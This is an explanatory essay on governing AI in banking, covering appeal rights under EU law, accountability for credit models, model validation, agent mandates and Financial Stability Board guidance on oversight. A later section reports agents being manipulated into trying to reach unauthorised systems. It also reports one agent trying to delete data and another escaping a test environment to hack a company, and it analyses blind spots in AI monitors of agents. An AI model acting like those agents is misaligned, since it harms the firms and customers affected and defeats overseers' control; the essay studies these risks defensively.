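The ruling covers only automated decisions as defined in Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when an officer decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If the decision significantly affects the customer in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives her no right to a review, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide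 the same right to an explanation.

It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act takes effect. The Act set the date at 2 August 2026, and the postponement to December 2027 covers the chapter on high-risk systems, which does not contain Article 86. Read literally, the Act already grants the right. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

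### A right to a second look

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives refused customers more practical help. It has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. A consumer can demand human intervention if the lender's assessment of her involves automated processing of personal data. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights, but it does not have to grant the loan after a review.

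Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive uses the word "involves", so the caterer can ask for a review even if an officer who used a score played a real part in the original decision. She would not have this protection if she wanted the money for a catering van, because the directive does not cover business borrowing.

Lenders may not use health data to assess creditworthiness, so the bank should not weigh the hospital letter that best explains her two bad months. In the model refusal letter, the bank therefore asks for invoices and bookings, which show that her income has recovered without showing why it fell. The ban protects people with chronic illnesses from lenders who would hold their diagnosis against them, but makes a temporary illness harder to explain.

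A directive takes effect through national law. France adopted its version by ordinance in September 2025, but several other governments missed the November deadline. If a country is late, a customer generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private bank, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### What makes an appeal real

If the caterer appeals and an employee runs the same model on the same file, it will return 9% again. A second run is the right remedy for a mistyped income, but the caterer's figures are correct. The model has no information suggesting that the next year will be better.

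Besides time and the freedom to disagree, the caterer's reviewer needs to be able to consider evidence the model cannot use, and needs a mandate to lend above the cut-off. If the committee has told every officer to refuse anyone whose estimated risk is over 8%, a reviewer who thinks the caterer is a good risk must still refuse her. The committee might allow exceptions up to an estimated 12% where the officer records a fact that the model did not have.

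Banks rarely publish how many customers appeal against automated refusals or how many succeed. The best-known figures are old and concern small businesses. In 2011 the large British banks set up an appeals process under an independent reviewer, Russel Griggs. In its first year it handled roughly 2,000 appeals, and the banks reversed the refusal in about four in ten of them.

People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so that rate does not mean that four in ten refusals were wrong. Suppose 12 of the 600 people refused in a day appeal and five succeed. The success rate is 42%, but the appeals changed fewer than 1% of the refusals. If the bank was also wrong about only 5% of the 588 who did not appeal, about 29 wrong refusals remain uncorrected.

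More people may appeal now that a chatbot can draft the letter in a minute. If 60 customers appeal in a day instead of 12, the bank's four officers will have half an hour for each appeal instead of two and a half hours. The bank can save the officers some time by learning from the appeals it grants. If several succeed because the customer's income had dropped briefly and then recovered, the bank can search its other refusals for the same pattern and write to those customers before they appeal.

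## Who answers inside the bank

If the caterer wins her appeal, she gets her loan, but nobody has yet explained why the bank refused her or who should have prevented it. The bank knows whom to ask when a loan officer decides alone, but when a model has learned from data to mark her down and a dozen people helped put it into use, it may seem that nobody is to blame. The model cannot be held accountable, since it holds no office and has nothing to lose.

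### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias thought this unfair when the machine learns, because neither can predict, even in principle, how it will behave. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

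In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons that commit war crimes. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, or the officer, who sent the weapon into battle but didn't choose its targets. Nobody can punish the weapon itself.

The argument is weaker for a credit model than for a weapon. A bank cannot predict which applicants its model will get wrong, but it can estimate how many. If the model recommends 600 refusals a day and 8% of them are wrong, the bank should expect about 48 mistakes a day. A credit committee that approves the model on those figures knowingly accepts the mistakes and can fairly be asked why. If the committee never asked for the figures, it is at fault for not knowing them.

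An AI agent that negotiates with customers in arrears is a harder case, because it might press them in a way that nobody at the bank had imagined or tested for, and the bank would then have had no error rate to accept. The bank would still have decided to let it talk to people who owe money. Matthias's claim that doing without such machines is unrealistic also applies less to a single bank, which can go back to its old scorecard and its own staff. A bank that has kept neither can't realistically do without the machines, but it put itself in that position.

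### The employee nearest to the mistake

An organisation may blame the wrong person rather than nobody. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

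In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one.

The reviewers at the imaginary bank are in a similar position. On a day with 800 files, they have time for at most 15 overrides. If 8% of the recommended refusals are wrong, that makes 64 mistakes:

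64 − 15 = 49

At least 49 wrong refusals will go out under a reviewer's name, even if the reviewers know which files to correct. Each reviewer looks responsible for any one of the 49 because she could have stopped it, but the team could not have stopped them all. She can fairly be expected to tell her manager that the queue is too long. Once she has, the people who decide on staffing have to explain the wrong refusals that remain.

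### Accepting responsibility with the job

An institution can decide who answers for a mistake before it happens. A ship's captain accepts when he takes command that he will answer for a grounding, even one that happens while he is asleep. A bank can likewise make a manager responsible for a lending model before the model refuses anyone a loan. She accepts that responsibility along with the post and the salary, so the bank does not have to work out who is responsible afterwards.

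This works well for compensation. It is fair to make the bank pay for the model's mistakes even if nobody was careless, because the bank chose the model, profits from it and can spread the cost over all its loans. But a person's agreement to be responsible is not enough to justify punishing her. Suppose a bank pays someone €300,000 a year to sign for every model, but gives her no staff, no access to test results and no power to switch a model off. Even though she took the job freely, fining her for a bad model would be unfair, and it would be useless because she could not have improved the model. The captain's case is different because he can set the course, choose the officer on watch and stay in port.

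It is therefore fair to hold someone responsible only to the extent that their post gives them the information and power to prevent the harm. Even when everyone does their job properly, the model will sometimes make a mistake that no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody deserves punishment for such a mistake, so part of Matthias's responsibility gap remains. But the bank still owes the customer a remedy, and a manager still owes an explanation.

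### Britain's named managers

Britain has built much of this into law. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming not to know what their subordinates were doing, or by pointing to collective decisions. In response, Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the bank must give regulators a statement of that manager's responsibilities.

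If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, she is guilty of misconduct if she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. The regulator has to prove this. Parliament first passed a version that required managers to prove their innocence, but replaced it before it took effect. A manager found guilty can be fined or banned from the industry.

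The reasonable-steps test would protect the woman who signs for models she cannot influence, at least if she had tried to get the power she lacked. But the regime does little for the caterer, because one mistaken refusal usually breaks no rule. That leaves no breach for the manager to have prevented, so the caterer's complaint is against the bank.

No senior management function covers AI specifically. The head of retail banking, the chief risk officer and the executive who runs the bank's technology may share responsibility for a lending model. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them.

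### Relying on a vendor

Regulators have already used the regime against a manager who trusted a supplier too much. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The supplier had written that it was ready, but parts of the letter only described what its own subcontractors were expected to achieve. The PRA found that Abarca should have questioned this.

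No AI was involved, but banks that buy AI run the same risk. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. According to Legal 500, 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for the most important systems they bought. A contract may let the bank recover some money, but a manager cannot learn from it whether the model works for self-employed people.

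The FCA repeated in November 2026 that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it from a vendor, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms have to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, including under stress.

The bank may also bear the financial loss when a vendor's model fails. Suppose a vendor charges €200,000 a year and its contract caps its liability at one year's fees. If a fault in the model leads the bank to compensate 460 people with €1,000 each, the bank bears at least €260,000 of the €460,000 total. The bank could negotiate a higher cap, but the right to test the model and to be told about changes before they go live would probably be worth more.

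### What counts as reasonable steps for AI

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough about AI, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports. The committee accused the authorities of a risky "wait and see" approach. In April the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England all rejected that description and replied that existing rules already apply to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

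The Committee had also wanted guidance on what senior managers must do, and in March the FCA promised to publish examples of good and poor practice. In July, before they appeared, the Mills Review, commissioned by the FCA's board, found broad confidence in the regime where AI supports human decisions, but expected trouble as systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) adds that the review raised the need for clearer guidance on reasonable steps. Brusnahan's *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach* reports that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, asked for the same.

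The FCA published its examples on 19 October 2026. They include 20 short case studies and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026). The FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it, so staff had no clear way to raise problems or challenge decisions when something went wrong. Some also lacked a formal process for testing and approving uses of AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise, and expects senior managers to seek out expertise they lack.

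David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). He has a point, since a head of lending who reads that oversight must be meaningful still does not know whether three minutes a file is enough. But a fixed number of minutes would not help her much either, because a bank could give every reviewer ten minutes and still penalise those who disagree with the model. She would probably learn more from published decisions about real managers, like the one about Abarca, which show what a manager knew, what he failed to ask and why the regulator thought he should have asked it.

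Other authorities place responsibility on the institution without naming a person. In August 2025, a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India recommended that humans keep final authority and be able to override AI, and that whoever deploys a system remain accountable however autonomous it is. The European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its 2025 guide to the models that banks use to calculate their capital requires those built with machine learning to be explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

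### Checking the model

A senior manager cannot test a credit model herself, so she depends on model risk management, the procedures banks use to check whether their models work and to limit the damage when they do not. These procedures start with an inventory of every model in use. People who did not build a model then validate it, usually before the bank first uses it, and keep checking it afterwards.

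In Britain, the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. *AI Governance for Financial Services* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026) summarises its expectations for AI in material decisions as an inventory, a risk classification, independent validation and continuous monitoring. The PRA also expects the bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, including any model that was never validated.

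On 17 April 2026, the three main American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, they describe validation as examining whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, comparing its predictions with what later happened, and watching for changes in customers or markets that could make it unreliable. They also call for "effective challenge" by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A validator whose reports nobody has to act on would lack that standing.

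When a bank buys a model, the regulators accept that the vendor may keep its code secret. The bank should still find out how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, and should compare the model's predictions with actual results.

The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

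The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving. The regulators expect a bank's general risk management to cover such systems, and said they would soon ask for information on how banks use them. In June, The Financial Express's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that the regulators were examining lenders' use of AI more closely.

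The guidance covers the model that gave the caterer a 9% risk of default, so validators should test it. The exclusion leaves out the language model that summarised her finances for the reviewer, although an omission in the summary could settle the case just as easily. Waiting may be sensible if rules written in 2026 would be obsolete by 2028, but a bank can test summaries without new theory. It can take 200 files, have experienced officers list the facts that matter in each, and count how many of those facts the summaries leave out.

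Simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind them are also excluded. The rule that refuses everyone above 8% only compares two numbers, and the screen that preselects "refuse" is ordinary software. A validator could approve the calculation of the 9% without asking who chose the 8%, although the regulators do include vendor-supplied values among the things to check. The PRA's approach is better here because it asks banks to consider similar controls for rules and algorithms that materially affect decisions but are not strictly models.

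### One wrong refusal

Suppose the caterer's appeal succeeds and the bank investigates. It finds that the vendor trained the model mostly on employees, and that the model overestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people. The bank's own developer had adapted the model, and a validator had approved it after testing it on 10,000 loans made before the cut-off existed:

| | Loans | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults |
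|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 9,500 | 380 | 380 |
| Self-employed | 500 | 45 | 30 |
| All borrowers | 10,000 | 425 | 410 |

The validator looked only at the bottom row, where a difference of 15 defaults could easily be chance. If the model were right, a shortfall that large among the self-employed alone would occur only about once in a hundred times. The validator already had the data and could have separated out the self-employed in an afternoon.

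Other people also had chances to prevent the refusal:

| | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Few self-employed people were in the training data | The data, or the warnings given to buyers |
| Developer at the bank | The bank's customers differed from the vendor's | How the bank adapted the model, or whether it used it for the self-employed |
| Validator | The model overestimated this group's risk | Approval, or the conditions attached to it |
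| Product owner | Reviewers had three minutes and a preset refusal | The screen, and a request for more staff |
| Reviewer | The caterer's recent bookings were good, if there was time to look | This one refusal |
| Senior manager | Nobody had tested the model by type of employment | Whether the bank used the model at all |

Hardly any of this fits Matthias's description of behaviour that nobody could have predicted. The difficulty is closer to what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that each can point to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the related point that complex technological systems spread tasks over many people and components, so it is harder to say who is responsible. The vendor can say that the bank should have tested the model on its own customers. The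 developer relied on the validator, who may have followed a bank policy that required only overall accuracy.

The reviewer has the best excuse, even though her name is on the refusal. She could have prevented the caterer's refusal, but she could not have discovered the pattern from one file. The validator has a much weaker excuse, unless the policy really did limit the test. If it did, the people who wrote the policy have to explain why.

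The senior manager could not have known about the caterer, but her job was to make sure that someone put together what different people knew. Without any mathematics, she could have asked which groups of customers the validator had tested and whether the reviewers had time to disagree. If she asked and was given a false answer, she has probably taken reasonable steps. If she never asked, naming her in advance was useful because she cannot say it was somebody else's job. The credit committee has to answer for the 8%. Even if its members can defend that figure, they may have been wrong to apply it to estimates that nobody had checked for the self-employed.

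### What the bank has to keep

A bank cannot carry out this investigation if it has kept only the refusal letter and a score. Wells Fargo took about six years to tell one family that it had wrongly refused them a loan modification. To find customers it wrongly refused, a bank needs the figures it used at the time, and may need them long after the software has changed and the staff have left.

For the caterer, the file would have to contain:

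- the data the model received, where each figure came from, and any corrections
- the exact version of the model, including the steps that turned her bank statements into inputs, and the score it produced
- the cut-off in force that day, with the minute in which the committee approved it
- the AI summary as the reviewer saw it, the instructions behind it and the documents it drew on
- what the reviewer opened, how long she had, what she decided and why
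- the reasons the bank gave the caterer, and what happened on appeal

The bank should also be able to link the file to the validation report, the screen design and the number of reviewers on duty, and name who approved each. Without those links, an investigator is likely to blame the reviewer who signed.

A conventional scoring model will return the same score if the bank runs the old version on the old data. A language model may word its summary differently each time, and its vendor may have retired the version the bank used. The bank therefore has to save the original summary, because an explanation from a newer model would only be a guess about what the old one did.

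Storage is cheap, so cost is a poor reason not to keep a file on each refusal. With 600 refusals a day, 250 working days a year and two megabytes per file, the files would take up about 300 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

The law often lets banks discard records sooner than an investigator would want. American lenders must generally keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after telling her the decision, which would not have covered the six years in the Wells Fargo case. The EU's AI Act sets a general minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, but leaves banks to keep theirs under financial services law. Data protection law also forbids a bank to hold personal data longer than it needs to. A bank could reasonably keep refusal files, with restricted access, until the customer can no longer sue, and then delete them.

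A bank can check whether its records are good enough with a small annual test. Someone who had no part in the original decisions could pick twenty old refusals and try to reproduce each score and name the person who approved the cut-off. If the reviewer cannot do this for a refusal from three years ago, the bank could not do it for a court or a supervisor.

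## Setting the limits of a delegation to AI

A bank's credit committee must choose which decisions to delegate to AI and on what terms. This is harder than finding out afterwards, from good records, who delegated a decision. A delegation can be foolish even if it is open, authorised and revocable, the conditions under which, on the permissive reading, AI may decide. A model's accuracy alone does not justify delegation either, because the bank may be unable to notice or undo the model's rare mistakes.

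### Consequence, reversibility, verifiability and scope

Consequence is how much harm a wrong decision does, and to whom. A bank that counts only its own losses will misjudge this, because a wrong refusal can harm the applicant far more than it harms the bank. Reversibility is whether the bank can undo the decision, how quickly, and how much of the harm remains afterward. Verifiability is whether anyone can find out that the decision was wrong, and how soon. Scope is how many cases the delegation covers and how wide a range of things the software may do.

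These properties affect one another. Suppose a faulty update to the bank's fraud software starts blocking 1,000 legitimate card payments a day. Customers complain at once, and the bank reverses the update after two hours:

1,000 × 2 ÷ 24 ≈ 83 payments

Another faulty update makes the lending model wrongly refuse 30 extra applicants a day. None of them can prove that she would have repaid, so the bank discovers the fault only at its annual review, 250 working days later:

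30 × 250 = 7,500 applicants

The lending fault caused far fewer mistakes a day but harmed many more people, because nobody noticed it. If the bank had checked a sample of refusals every month (about 21 working days), it could have stopped the fault after 630 mistakes. A bank can therefore make a decision safer to delegate by changing how it carries the decision out, such as by checking sooner or by holding a doubtful payment for an hour before rejecting it.

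Singapore's authorities take a similar approach. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk. A bank's board and senior managers would oversee that risk, and the bank would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees the digital sector, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in any industry. Under the framework, organisations should consider whether an agent can only read data or also change it, and whether they can reverse what it does. They should also monitor agents while they run, and require human approval at checkpoints such as payments and permanent deletions.

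### Five decisions

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can the bank undo it? | Who would notice? | Cases | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a card payment | Usually small | Within minutes | The customer, at once | Thousands a day | Software |
| Refuse a €20,000 loan | Moderate | On appeal | Often nobody | Hundreds a day | Software, with an officer on appeal |
| Close an account | Severe for the customer | Only partly | The customer, though the bank may not believe her | A few a day | An employee |
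| Approve a €40 million corporate loan | Severe for the bank | Hardly, after paying out | The bank, perhaps years later | A few a month | The credit committee |
| Lend to a director | Favouritism at the top | Hardly, after paying out | Employees who may not dare to object | A few a year | The board, above a legal threshold |

Software should block suspicious card payments because a person could not do it in time. The bank can limit the harm from mistaken blocks by letting the software stop only the payment, not the whole account, and by asking the customer in the app whether the payment is hers. If the block lasts more than a few hours, a person should take over, since a traveller without a working card can be in serious trouble by evening.

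The rules that determine which payments are blocked need more care than individual blocks, because one bad rule can stop thousands of payments. In its June 2026 consultation, the Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud team reviews every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and, by this account, helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in a year. Losses can fall for other reasons too, but it is sensible to let software decide on single payments and leave the much rarer decisions that affect thousands to people.

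The caterer's €20,000 loan is harder to decide, mainly because a wrong refusal is hard to detect. The committee could let the software refuse her if the committee also provides an appeal to an officer who may lend above the cut-off, and checks a sample of uncontested refusals. The bank discovers a wrong approval when the borrower stops paying, but by then she has the money, so a daily cap on the software's lending would help. With a cap of €3 million, a fault could produce at most 150 bad loans of this size before the next morning.

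An employee should decide whether to close an account. The customer's wages and rent pass through it, and reopening it a month later does not undo a missed rent payment. The bank is often acting on a suspicion it cannot prove. Closures are also rare enough that one employee could review three a day and spend two hours on each. EU anti-money-laundering rules will require human intervention in some of these decisions. Giving notice makes a closure easier to reverse, and Britain has raised the usual minimum notice period from two months to 90 days for accounts opened since 28 April 2026.

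For the corporate loan, human time is cheap compared with the possible loss. Suppose five committee members each spend ten hours on the file, at €150 an hour, and the bank would lose 45% of the €40 million in a default:

50 × €150 = €7,500

0.45 × €40,000,000 = €18,000,000

A 50-hour review of the €40 million loan pays for itself if it lowers the probability of default by about 0.04 percentage points. The same review of the caterer's loan would have to lower her probability of default by 83 points. For the larger loan, a model also has few comparable loans to learn from.

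AI can still prepare the file. The FSB describes a medium-sized regional bank that uses generative AI to draft credit proposals for smaller businesses, cutting the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The system extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy. If that rate applies to each figure, a proposal with 50 figures could contain almost ten mistakes. Newer models probably do better, but someone should still check the numbers before the committee relies on them.

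### Loans to the bank's own directors

A bank should treat a director's loan differently from anyone else's because everyone who could approve it received their authority, directly or indirectly, from a board on which the director sits. The four properties do not explain this difference, since the loan may be small and safe and the model may predict her repayments well.

American law reserves decisions on larger loans to a bank's insiders for its board. Regulation O, a Federal Reserve rule, covers loans to a bank's directors, executive officers and major shareholders, and to companies they control. Above a set threshold, a majority of the entire board must approve the loan in advance, and the borrower must stay out of both the vote and the discussion. The threshold is $25,000 or 5% of the bank's capital and surplus, whichever is higher, up to a maximum of $500,000, which applies to any bank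 with at least $10 million in capital and surplus.

Suppose a director of such a bank has a $300,000 mortgage there, and a company she controls asks to borrow $250,000. Regulation O combines the two, and the $550,000 total requires a board vote. On a nine-member board, five members must vote in favour, even if only six attend.

Using software to judge a director's loan does not remove the risk of favoritism, because the people who set its cut-off and handle its exceptions may well fear her. The board can use AI to add up her loans and to check that her terms are no better than those of comparable customers, which Regulation O also requires, but it cannot leave the vote to a model or to the head of lending. Below the threshold for a board vote, the bank may use its ordinary process, including an automated one, but she still cannot get special terms.

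### What a mandate for an agent must state

A scoring model returns a number, while an agent may be able to open records, send messages and move money. Its mandate therefore has to cover more. A bank that uses two agents to pay its suppliers might write this:

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Granted by | The chief operating officer, who may authorise supplier payments of up to €200,000 a day |
| Granted for | Agents A and B, in the version tested on 1 September, with the tools and instructions listed |
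| Permitted acts | Match invoices to orders and deliveries; propose payments to approved suppliers |
| Forbidden acts | Add a supplier, change bank details, split an invoice, pass permissions to another agent |
| Amounts | Up to €100,000 per invoice; up to €150,000 a day for both agents together |
| Human approval | First payment to a supplier, recently changed bank details, no record of delivery, anything not listed |
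| Expiry | 31 March, unless she renews it after reading a report on errors |
| Withdrawal | She or the duty manager may suspend either agent at any time; two named employees then take over |

The chief operating officer cannot grant more authority than she has, so the agents' limit must fit within her €200,000. The mandate names a version because an agent that gains a new tool may be able to do things that nobody tested. According to the FSB's final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), agents' actions and capabilities can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". An expiry date makes someone review the arrangement. The named employees make withdrawal practical, because the duty manager will hesitate to suspend the agents if nobody else can pay the suppliers.

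A bank should not rely on the agents to keep to these terms. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A human clerk who exceeds her limit can lose her job, but an agent faces no such deterrent, so the payment system itself has to reject a €110,000 invoice, whatever the agent's instructions are.

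The FSB's June draft contains several controls of this kind. Banks give each agent its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires. They can keep agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to execute each transaction, or require two authorisations above a certain value. They also record which tools and data an agent uses. An invoice agent that starts reading customers' loan files has gone beyond its task, even if all its payments are correct.

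A mandate binds people inside the bank, but a customer who loses money has not seen it. Foveal Risk Advisory fairly complained to the FSB that the draft treated human oversight as an internal matter and omitted what happens when an agent's action affects a consumer's payment rights. If an agent takes €500 from the wrong customer's account, the bank owes her a refund whether or not the agent stayed within its limits, and someone needs the authority to pay it promptly.

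### Two payments against one limit

Suppose agents A and B each propose a payment of €90,000 on the same morning. Both invoices are genuine and below the limit of €100,000 per invoice. The payment system compares each proposal with the shared daily limit of €150,000, and since neither payment has gone out yet, both pass. Together they come to €180,000, which exceeds the daily limit by €30,000.

The bank can prevent this by reserving part of the limit as soon as it approves a payment:

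| How the system counts | A proposes €90,000 | B proposes €90,000 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed payments only | €150,000 available, approved | €150,000 available, approved | €180,000 |
| Completed and reserved payments | €150,000 available, approved | €60,000 available, sent to an employee | €90,000 |

The system has to check the limit and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, B's check can happen between A's check and A's reservation. If A's payment later fails, the system should release the €90,000. It should not reserve money for a proposed payment, because an agent could then use up the day's limit with proposals that nobody would approve.

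Human approval might not catch a problem that shows only when two transactions are viewed together. If two managers each see one invoice, and nothing is wrong with either invoice on its own, both managers will reasonably approve. The same can happen when two lending agents deal with different companies that have the same owner.

Agents that work in sequence create other risks. Ramasamy S, in *Response to Consultation*, asked the FSB to say more about handoffs between agents. For example, one agent might confirm that a supplier exists, and the next might take this to mean that the supplier's bank details are correct. Each agent would have done its own task properly, but nobody would have checked the bank details.

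### The Financial Stability Board's two texts

In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB) listed several forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves every decision, which may suit health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. With a human on the loop, people step in periodically or when needed, as when a chatbot passes a frustrated customer to an employee. A human in command decides how much autonomy a system gets, sets its boundaries and manages its overall effects. The FSB intends this form for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

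The list also includes kill switches, which can shut a system down completely or return its work to people in stages, and contestability, which lets customers appeal. A bank can combine these forms. The caterer's bank would put a committee in command and let her appeal, while an account closure would have an employee in the loop.

The labels do not show whether the oversight works, since an officer who has three minutes per file and a form preset to "refuse" still counts as "in the loop". The FSB's draft therefore adds the standard that people must have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Banks tend to overlook incentive, as the imaginary bank did when it required written reasons only for overrides. The FSB suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their oversight. It also wants banks to investigate reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, as well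 as patterns of overrides that suggest the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

The FSB (2026) lists more than a hundred organisations and individuals who responded to the consultation, including JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. DIGIT reports that the final text, published on 15 October 2026, has 12 voluntary practices, which firms can adapt to their size and risks.

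The FSB has strengthened its advice on agents. According to CNA, it now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The amount alone is a poor trigger, because a payment of €90,000 to a supplier the bank has used for ten years may be safer than one of €4,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. An agent may also fail to recognise that a case is risky, so the payment system itself should apply as many of the triggers as it can.

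The final text also replaces the draft's advice to adapt personnel procedures to "synthetic employees" with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Some personnel procedures remain useful, such as giving each agent an identity and removing its access when its work ends. But the comparison could lead a manager to assume that an agent will follow unstated rules as an employee would. If she tells an experienced clerk to pay every overdue invoice by Friday, he will understand that he still may not split a €130,000 invoice into two payments to get under the limit. An agent given the same instruction might split the invoice, so the specimen mandate forbids it.

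### When nobody can approve every act

Suppose the bank's agents make 10,000 small payments a day, and an employee needs three minutes to check one. If each employee works 450 minutes a day, checking every payment would take 67 employees. An agent may also take dozens of steps before each payment, and approving those steps as well would cost more than doing the work by hand.

MSP Advisory told the FSB that its draft identified the risks of agents precisely but governed them "with the weakest tools available". It read the draft as conceding that people cannot monitor agents in real time at scale, and that detecting a problem may require another AI agent. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* read the draft the same way. It noted that JPMorgan planned to use agents in 2026 that run for hours on their own, although the bank's chief analytics officer,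 Derek Waldron, said that longer-running agents were not yet secure enough for corporate use. The FSB accepts that AI may have to do the monitoring, but says that firms and individuals remain accountable.

The case for an AI monitor is strong on paper. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 payments are wrong, and the monitor flags 95% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones:

95 + 198 = 293 payments for people to check

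Two employees can do that in a day, and only five wrong payments get through. The monitor also reads every record and is not affected by fatigue.

The calculation assumes that the monitor can recognise the agents' mistakes. If both use the same underlying model, they may misread the same invoices. Suppose the monitor cannot detect half of the errors at all. It then catches about 48 of the 100 and misses 52, ten times as many as before. The employees would hardly notice, because flagged payments would fall only from 293 to 246.

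To find this out, people have to check some payments that the monitor did not flag. Checking 200 a day for 20 working days should uncover about two errors if the monitor works as intended, and about 21 if it has the blind spot. The checks take 600 minutes a day, so the bank needs three or four employees in all, still far fewer than 67. Using a monitor from another developer might also help, though models trained on similar data can share weaknesses. Some controls, such as the shared limit of €150,000, need no AI.

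An AI monitor also has a cut-off, the level of suspicion at which it alerts an employee. Raising it would save staff time but let more wrong payments through. If an engineer sets it to keep the queue of alerts short, the bank repeats the mistake it made when an analyst chose 8% to even out the officers' workload. The monitor therefore also needs a mandate from someone entitled to decide how many wrong payments the bank will accept.

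### Deciding by rule

Even with all this in place, the credit committee will never see the caterer's file. One might say that the committee has therefore decided nothing about her, since nobody can decide a case without knowing it exists.

People often decide cases in advance. Regulation O allows a board to approve a line of credit for a director, who may then draw on it for 14 months without another vote. The board has decided on those loans, even though it does not know when the director will take them. In the same way, a committee that refuses everyone above 8% has decided to refuse an applicant at 9%, whoever she is, because it chose the rule knowing what would happen to people like her.

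The committee has decided much less when its rule leaves the outcome open. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but somebody has to decide whether it excludes roller skates. Hart called this the open texture of rules. A numerical cut-off leaves little open, while an instruction to an agent to "recover overdue debts fairly" leaves a great deal. If the agent offers one customer three months' grace and sends another to a debt collector, the committee has chosen only to let the agent decide, not either outcome.

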